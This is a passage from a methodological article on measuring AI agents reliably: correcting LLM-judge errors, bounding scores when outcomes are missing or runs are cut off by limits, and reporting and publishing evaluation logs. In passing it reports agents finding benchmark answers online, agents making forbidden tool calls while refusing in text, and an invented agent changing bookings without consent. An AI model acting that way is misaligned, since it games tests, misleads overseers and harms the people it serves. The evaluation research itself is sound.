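#### When the correction breaks down

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how much better the judge is than guessing. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes failed runs as often as successful ones. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, the denominator is 0.10, so a one-point change in the judge's pass rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes a judge better than random guessing, and offers a different method that puts limits on how bad the judge can be.

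Too few labels can have the same effect. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates there were below zero. Many evaluators replace a negative result with zero, which gives a possible number but hides a sign that the sample is small or that the error rates are wrong or don't fit the runs in question.

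The formula also fails when the judge finds nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions over several turns, a judge flagged no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23, and a count of zero can't be scaled up. The study's other corrections are only rough, for two reasons. Nobody had measured the judge's specificity, and its sensitivity was measured on patterns of defects, but the formula needed the sensitivity for single turns. Evaluators can easily make the same mistake if they measure a judge's errors on separate requirements and use them to correct the pass rate for whole runs.

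Measuring the judge's errors on one agent and using them to correct every agent's score can widen a false gap between agents. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.80 for agent A and 0.60 for agent B, because it often passes B's failed runs when they end with a confident message. The judge passes 57.5% of A's runs and 67.5% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 50% for A and about 63% for B, which widens the false gap from 10 points to about 13.

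Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real data. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro test, one judge's denominator was about 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. A comparison using shared error rates on these questions favored the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's denominator, the difference between them, and confidence intervals. This requires labels for every model, which is much of the work that sharing error rates was meant to avoid.

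Prediction-powered inference is a useful alternative when people have labeled some of each agent's runs. It starts from the pass rate in the labeled runs and adds some fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the runs and its pass rate on the labeled ones. In Fiedler's simulations, a version called PPI++ performed much better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the judge was poor. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays valid when the labeled runs have a different mix of successes and failures from the rest, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether a run succeeded. That condition is doubtful for agents, since Advani found that judges respond to confident wording. It is therefore safer to have people label a random sample of each agent's runs.

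### When a ranking is undetermined

Missing outcomes can make it impossible to say which of two agents did better. The following agents each had 200 runs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Known passes | 100 | 88 |
| Unknown outcomes | 10 | 40 |
| Unknown runs counted as failures | 50% | 44% |
| Unknown runs dropped | 52.6% | 55% |
| Bounds | 50% to 55% | 44% to 64% |

A leads if runs with unknown outcomes count as failures, but B leads if they are excluded. The bounds overlap, so the evidence doesn't show which agent is ahead. To bound the difference, the evaluator subtracts one agent's highest possible rate from the other's lowest, as Manski does. B could be as much as 11 points behind A or 14 points ahead.

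The evaluator can then work out what pass rate B's unknown runs would need for B to lead. If both agents' unknown runs passed at the same rate, B would lead when that rate exceeded 40%. If all of A's unknown runs failed, B's would need to pass more than 30% of the time, and if all of A's passed, more than 55%. B's unknown runs affect the comparison most because there are more of them. If an audit of 20 of them found 6 passes, B's overall rate would be about 50%. That equals A's lowest possible rate, so B would be unlikely to lead. Grading A's ten unknown runs as well would show how large A's lead was.

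With more agents, the evaluator can rank one above another only where its lower bound is higher than the other's upper bound, and leave the remaining pairs unordered. Ranking every pair can produce wrong orderings. When Liu graded every run for the 27 airline entries under the two scaffolds, 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings reversed. Even when the bounds don't overlap, a small gap between them could still be due to chance. Liu makes this point about the individual models, whose gaps of a few points rest on only one or two sets of about 41 runs.

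### Runs stopped by a limit

When a run hits a token or time limit before the agent solves the task, whether it counts as a failure depends on the claim. If the claim is that the agent solves tasks within that limit, the run failed. If the claim is about what the agent could do with more tokens or time, the outcome is unknown, and statisticians call the run censored. The evaluator knows that any success would have come after the limit, but not whether the agent would have succeeded.

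McFadyen and colleagues report a cumulative success curve, which shows the share of runs that have reached a correct answer by each token count. They describe scores from runs with tight token limits as "budget-censored lower bounds". They gave six models up to 30 million tokens per run and measured how much the success rate rose beyond the budgets typical of published evaluations.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
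|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A low limit understates capability only slightly on HealthBench but considerably on the first two benchmarks. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also let each run submit many answers and credited the best one. When a secondary analysis counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, so the curves show what a model can achieve with retries, not how often its final answer is right.

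Evaluators can bound the success rate when some runs are censored if they record why each run stopped. When models on TerminalBench were told whether each answer was correct, 65.8% of runs succeeded, 13.2% ran out of tokens and 21.0% stopped because the model kept repeating an answer. If only the runs that ran out of tokens count as censored, the success rate with an unlimited budget would be between 65.8% and 79.0%. The upper figure assumes that the models that repeated answers would never have recovered. A separate language model decided when answers were repetitive, so those runs were also stopped by a kind of limit.

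Under a time limit, scores also depend on how fast the software runs. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had timed out, with the share ranging from 18% under Google's Gemini CLI to 68% under Claude Code. They then allowed some agents up to 32 times the usual time. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own, but extra time closed most of the gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The standard scores therefore understated what the models could do with the slower harness.

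McFadyen and colleagues measured their gain of 1.3 points on TerminalBench from the top of the typical range, equivalent to a limit of 3.3 hours. Much of the benefit of extra time had presumably come before that point, so their result does not necessarily conflict with this one.

If runs had different limits, the evaluator can combine them with a Kaplan–Meier curve, a method from medical statistics for patients who leave a study early. Suppose that 50 runs had a limit of 5 million tokens and another 50 had a limit of 10 million. In each group, 20 runs succeed within the first 5 million tokens. The 30 unfinished runs in the first group stop there, while 6 of the 30 in the second group succeed before their limit. The chance of remaining unsolved is 60 / 100 up to 5 million tokens and 24 / 30 from there to 10 million, so the estimated success rate by 10 million is

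1 − (0.60 × 0.80) = 52%.

Counting all the stopped runs as failures would give a success rate of 46%, and dropping the 30 that stopped early would give 66%. The method uses each run for as long as the evaluator could observe it. It can't estimate success beyond 10 million tokens, because no run went past that point.

The calculation assumes that the limit had nothing to do with how a run was going. If the evaluator stopped the runs that looked hopeless, the remaining runs would be unusually promising, and the estimate would be too high. A run that ends because the agent submits a wrong answer or gives up isn't censored, so it should stay in the calculation as unsolved. Removing it would assume that the agent might have succeeded later.

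The same tools can describe other events. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses Kaplan–Meier curves for the step at which an agent makes a claim that ends the episode, and treats agents that make no such claim within 20 steps as censored. It also reports the average number of steps before a claim, up to that limit, which summarizes the results without guessing what would have happened later.

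Limits can also distort comparisons over time. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reach higher success rates at large budgets, mostly because they solve harder tasks and do so more reliably. A fixed, low limit may therefore hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. The researchers recommend comparing models at equal budgets across a wide range. If one agent leads at 1 million tokens and another at 10 million, the evaluator should report both results.

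## Reporting what was seen, inferred and left unknown

Most readers of an evaluation see only a model's name and one score. They won't learn about missing runs, reconstructed steps or judge errors unless the evaluator reports them beside the score. Each item in the table prevents a particular misreading.

| Item | What to state | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Whether the score concerns the result, the means, general skill or harm | A correct result shows that the agent kept to the rules |
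| Layers recorded | Which layers the evaluator has, and for how many runs | "We found no violation" means that there was none |
| Graded fraction | How many runs started and how many reached the grader | A zero always means that the agent failed |
| Evidence coverage | The share of requirements that the evidence decides | A score based on three requirements covers all ten |
| Dropped and failed runs | A count for each reason | The percentage describes every run |
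| Rule for unknown outcomes | Failures, exclusions or bounds | Two agents' scores are comparable when the rules differ |
| Credit from inference | The share of credit that rests on reconstruction or self-report | Somebody observed every credited step |
| Judge accuracy | Errors in each direction, and the number of human labels | The judge's pass rate is the agent's success rate |
| Grader version | Versions of the grader and the task data | A higher score after a grader update is progress |

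If there is room for only one extra line, the most useful facts are the numbers of runs started, graded and passed, because readers can work out the bounds from them.

### How often software reports failed runs

Few evaluators could fill in that table from what their software prints. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, read the code of 50 popular repositories for training or evaluating models and agents. They checked what happens when a run crashes, a tool fails or a judge returns something unreadable. None of the 50 shows the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. Eleven fold serious failures into the score, 31 drop failures without a visible count, and 9 log them somewhere else. (The total is 51 because one repository, simple-evals, handles failures in two ways and counts twice.)

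The audit specifies the version of each repository and cites the lines of code behind each verdict, so others can check the verdicts. But Masters and colleagues chose the 50 repositories to cover five categories rather than at random, and fifteen are frameworks for training models, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is across all agent software. The audit also covers only what the code reports, and a paper can report more. *AgentTime*, for instance, states how many of its runs have no score. Still, anyone who copies a headline score from one of these programs will leave out the failures unless they count them separately.

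### Scoring the same outputs under different rules

In a second test, Masters and colleagues took saved outputs from public releases and changed only the rule that turned them into a score.

| Benchmark | Rules compared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Variants of the scoring code | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Variants of the scoring code | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Four graders, including fixed rules and an LLM judge | 4.17 points |
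| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Missing patches count as failures or drop out | The gap between two agents falls from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Final database or the agent's tool calls | 16.9 points, and two models swap places |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Better than the median entry or good enough for gold | 34.2% falls to 13.3% |

The largest change, 20.9 points on MLE-Bench, is the least surprising, since beating half the entries and winning gold are different achievements. The reversal between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ-bench also involves two different claims, because an agent can leave the database in the right state after taking unexpected steps. These results are a good reason to state the scoring rule, but they don't show that either rule is wrong.

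The SWE-bench result is smaller but more relevant to missing outcomes. SWE-agent and Agentless used the same version of GPT-4o, but SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, while Agentless submitted none for 4. Dropping those tasks favors SWE-agent, which has more of them. The score alone doesn't show whether the agent gave up or the harness lost a finished patch.

The paper also lists 37 discrepancies between codebases, which need to be read more cautiously. The largest gap in task success, 24.6 points, is between the best and worst prompt templates for the same models. A different prompt can change the model's answer as well as its score, so this comparison doesn't hold the evidence fixed. One of the cost examples compares different benchmarks.

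### What a rollout card contains

A rollout is another word for a run. Masters and colleagues propose that every published score should come with a rollout card, a bundle of files with four parts:

- a record of each run, including the task, actions, results, files, timings and how the run ended, with failures entered like any other event;
- a list of the rules that produced each score, with the code or version where available;
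- a "drops manifest" for each score, which lists the parts of the record that the score used and the runs that it excluded;
- the terms of release, including what the publisher withheld and why.

For example, a leaderboard's manifest might show that the score doesn't include how long each action took. A reader who cares about speed would then know to check the full record.

A drops manifest lists the recorded data that a score excludes, but it doesn't cover anything the harness failed to record. A card for SWE-agent's GPT-5.5 runs could list every field correctly and still lack the tool calls that the harness discarded. Evaluators should add their pilot results, showing which planted actions each layer captured.

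Masters and colleagues have published 21 sets of card files and built card production into their own open-source software. They tested the idea only on existing releases, so the tests show what a card makes possible but not whether evaluators would fill one in carefully. They acknowledge that a card doesn't stop anyone from choosing a flattering metric.

### A sample results statement

Suppose that an evaluator tests an invented customer-service agent and reports the result in one line:

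> The agent solved 71% of customer-service tasks.

A full statement of the same result might read:

> The agent passed between 64% and 74% of 300 runs (60 tasks, five attempts each, at most 50 steps per run). A pass means that the final database matched the reference. For new tasks of the same kind, the 95% interval for the pass rate is 54% to 83%. The grader scored 270 runs and passed 192. The other 30 have no known outcome because 18 stopped during a provider outage and 12 stopped when the container ran out of memory. The lower figure counts all 30 as failures, and the upper figure counts them all as passes. Both figures count the 21 runs that reached the step limit as failures. The log contains every tool call and result, but it lacks the model's full reasoning, which the provider withholds, and some customer replies, which were lost to a logging fault. For 15 of the passes, the harness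 lost the final database, and the evaluator rebuilt it from the tool calls. No run was passed on the basis of the agent's own account. The policy requires the customer's consent before any change, and the evidence is sufficient to determine whether the agent obtained it in 152 of the 192 passes (79%). An LLM judge reported violations in 22 of these 152, and human reviewers confirmed 16. On a separate set of 80 runs labeled by people, the judge detected 15 of 20 violations and wrongly flagged 3 of 60 compliant runs. The evaluation used grader version 1.3 and task data version 2.0, and the model and scaffold versions are in the log files.

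The 71% in the short version is 192 out of 270, which excludes the 30 unknown runs without saying so. Readers can use the full statement to test conclusions that they can't test from the percentage alone.

| Conclusion | Does the full statement support it? |
|---|---|
| The agent passed more than half of these runs | Yes. The lower figure is 64%, or 59% without the 15 rebuilt databases |
| It would pass more than half of runs on similar new tasks | Yes, but narrowly, since the interval starts at 54% |
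| It did better than a rival that passed 70% of its runs on the same tasks | No. The range includes 70% |
| It sometimes changed a booking without consent | Yes. People confirmed 16 cases |
| It did so in only 16 of its passes | No. Another 40 passes are undecided, and the judge misses some violations |
| It ignored the consent rule on purpose | No. The log lacks the full reasoning, and the count of violations doesn't show a motive |
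| It lacks the skill for the tasks it failed | No. Some runs stopped at the step limit, and a failed run has other possible causes |

Readers can also apply their own assumptions. For example, a reader who thinks the agent caused the 12 memory failures can count those tasks as failed, which lowers the upper figure from 74% to 70%.

A leaderboard has no room for five paragraphs, but it could show "64–74%, outcome only, 270 of 300 runs graded, grader 1.3" and link to the rest.

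### What current guidance asks for

Official guidance recommends many of these items. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom and the United States. It says outside evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start and refer to that definition in the report. They should keep the judge's logs as well as the model's, label each log as a debugging or final run, and record the model version, provider, code version and settings. They should also check automated scoring against human judgments, measure uncertainty, and note any run in which the model mentions that it is being tested.

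Its formal scope excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. It gives no rule for scoring runs whose outcome is unknown.

In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released AI 800-2, a draft guide to voluntary practices. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers language models and agents, and one of its three main parts is about analyzing and reporting results. NIST took comments until the end of March. One of them, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), presents findings on how reliably agents perform. The International Network's July guidance still cites the January draft.

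*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, whose contributors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the US center, METR and Princeton, says that whether to exclude affected logs, fill in missing values or use incomplete data depends on the purpose of the analysis. In their own example, the researchers removed empty and incomplete runs from a set of cybersecurity tests. Their description of this step gives the number of transcripts left, 1,247, but not the number removed. That omission may be harmless in an example about detecting refusals, but readers of a report on success rates would need to know how many were removed.

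Kirgis and colleagues call for the most openness. They want developers and benchmark creators to release logs by default, with restricted access where necessary. They also propose compatible log formats and a public register of known faults in each benchmark. Such a register would have helped people using HAL's airline results, because the archived files still contain the errors Liu found.

### Publishing logs

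The best reason to publish logs is that other people can use them to answer questions the evaluator didn't ask. Masters and colleagues did this with the released records of GAP, a test of how agents with tools respond to harmful requests. GAP had labeled 4,855 written responses as safe. In 1,002 of those cases (20.6%), the agent also made a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of these it had visibly refused the request in its text. The analysis required no new runs, and anyone can now check the figure. The finding may be less novel than Masters and colleagues suggest, since the GAP paper's title already says that text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety.

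The main argument against publishing logs is contamination. Logs usually contain the tasks and often the solutions, so a later model may be trained on them or an agent may find them online, as some of HAL's agents found benchmark answers. Some evaluators therefore keep their test items private. Defense One (2026) reports that a new NIST testing program gives models "blind data" that is not intended for training.

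Contamination matters more if the tasks will be used again. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had agents work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose original authors graded the results. The study released the reviews, the agents' code repositories and the logs. This probably did little harm, because the questions would lose most of their value as a test once the papers appeared. For a benchmark that stays in use, an evaluator can publish logs from retired tasks and restrict the rest.

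Privacy matters less in a simulation like τ-bench, where the customers are invented, than in a test that uses real accounts. Redaction protects privacy, but it can create new unseen steps. If a program blanks out every name, a reader can no longer tell whether the agent refunded the right customer. Replacing each name with a consistent label, such as "Customer 1", keeps that evidence. The evaluator should score the runs before redacting them and mark each removal with its reason.

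Kirgis and colleagues argue that anonymization and restricted access can deal with contamination, privacy and trade secrets. Their argument is convincing for privacy, but anonymization does nothing about contamination because removing names leaves the answers in place. Restricted access helps with all three, but whoever controls it could deny it to likely critics. The access rules should therefore specify who decides, on what grounds and by when.

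Rollout cards allow five levels of release, which differ in what an outsider can check.

| Release | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Full log | Any score or claim that the record can support |
| Redacted log | The same, except where the answer depends on removed text |
| Restricted log | The same as the full log, but only for approved readers |
| Derived data, such as one row per run | The counts, the bounds and the rule for unknown outcomes |
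| Description only | Whatever the publisher states about the runs and versions, but not the results themselves |

An evaluator who can't release any log text can usually still release one row per run, with a coded task number, the outcome, the reason the run stopped and the grader version. These rows reveal very little about the tasks or the provider's methods, so contamination and trade secrets are weak reasons for withholding them.

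### Stating the limits on an outside evaluator's access

When a developer controls the evidence, the report should say what the evaluator asked for, what the developer provided and what it refused. It should also say who chose the runs, because if the developer picked them, the results describe only those runs. If the developer reviewed the text before publication, the report should say so and state what the developer could remove. METR's account of the July attack includes some of this information, such as OpenAI's limit of thirty verbatim excerpts.

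An evaluator can also identify evidence that readers can't see. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of a system called Praxa AI, cites an exact revision of a private code repository and says that the owner controls access. A supplementary file lists the evidence used and gives a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, for each item. Anyone who later gains access can use the hashes to check that the files are the same. The hashes don't show that the owner provided every relevant file, or that the audit interpreted the files correctly.

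For the invented customer-service agent, the statement about access might read:

> The evaluator chose the tasks and ran the agent. It asked the provider for the model's full reasoning but received summaries. The provider read a draft of this report and asked for one deletion, the name of an internal tool. Because the full reasoning is missing, the evaluator makes no claim about why the agent changed bookings without consent.

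The last sentence is the most important because it connects the refusal to a specific claim. A warning that "access was limited" would leave readers to guess whether the limits affect the pass rate, which they don't in this case. Negative findings need the same care. Evaluators should write that the agent made no unauthorized refund only if the tool log covers every way to issue one. Otherwise, they should write that the log contains no unauthorized refund.
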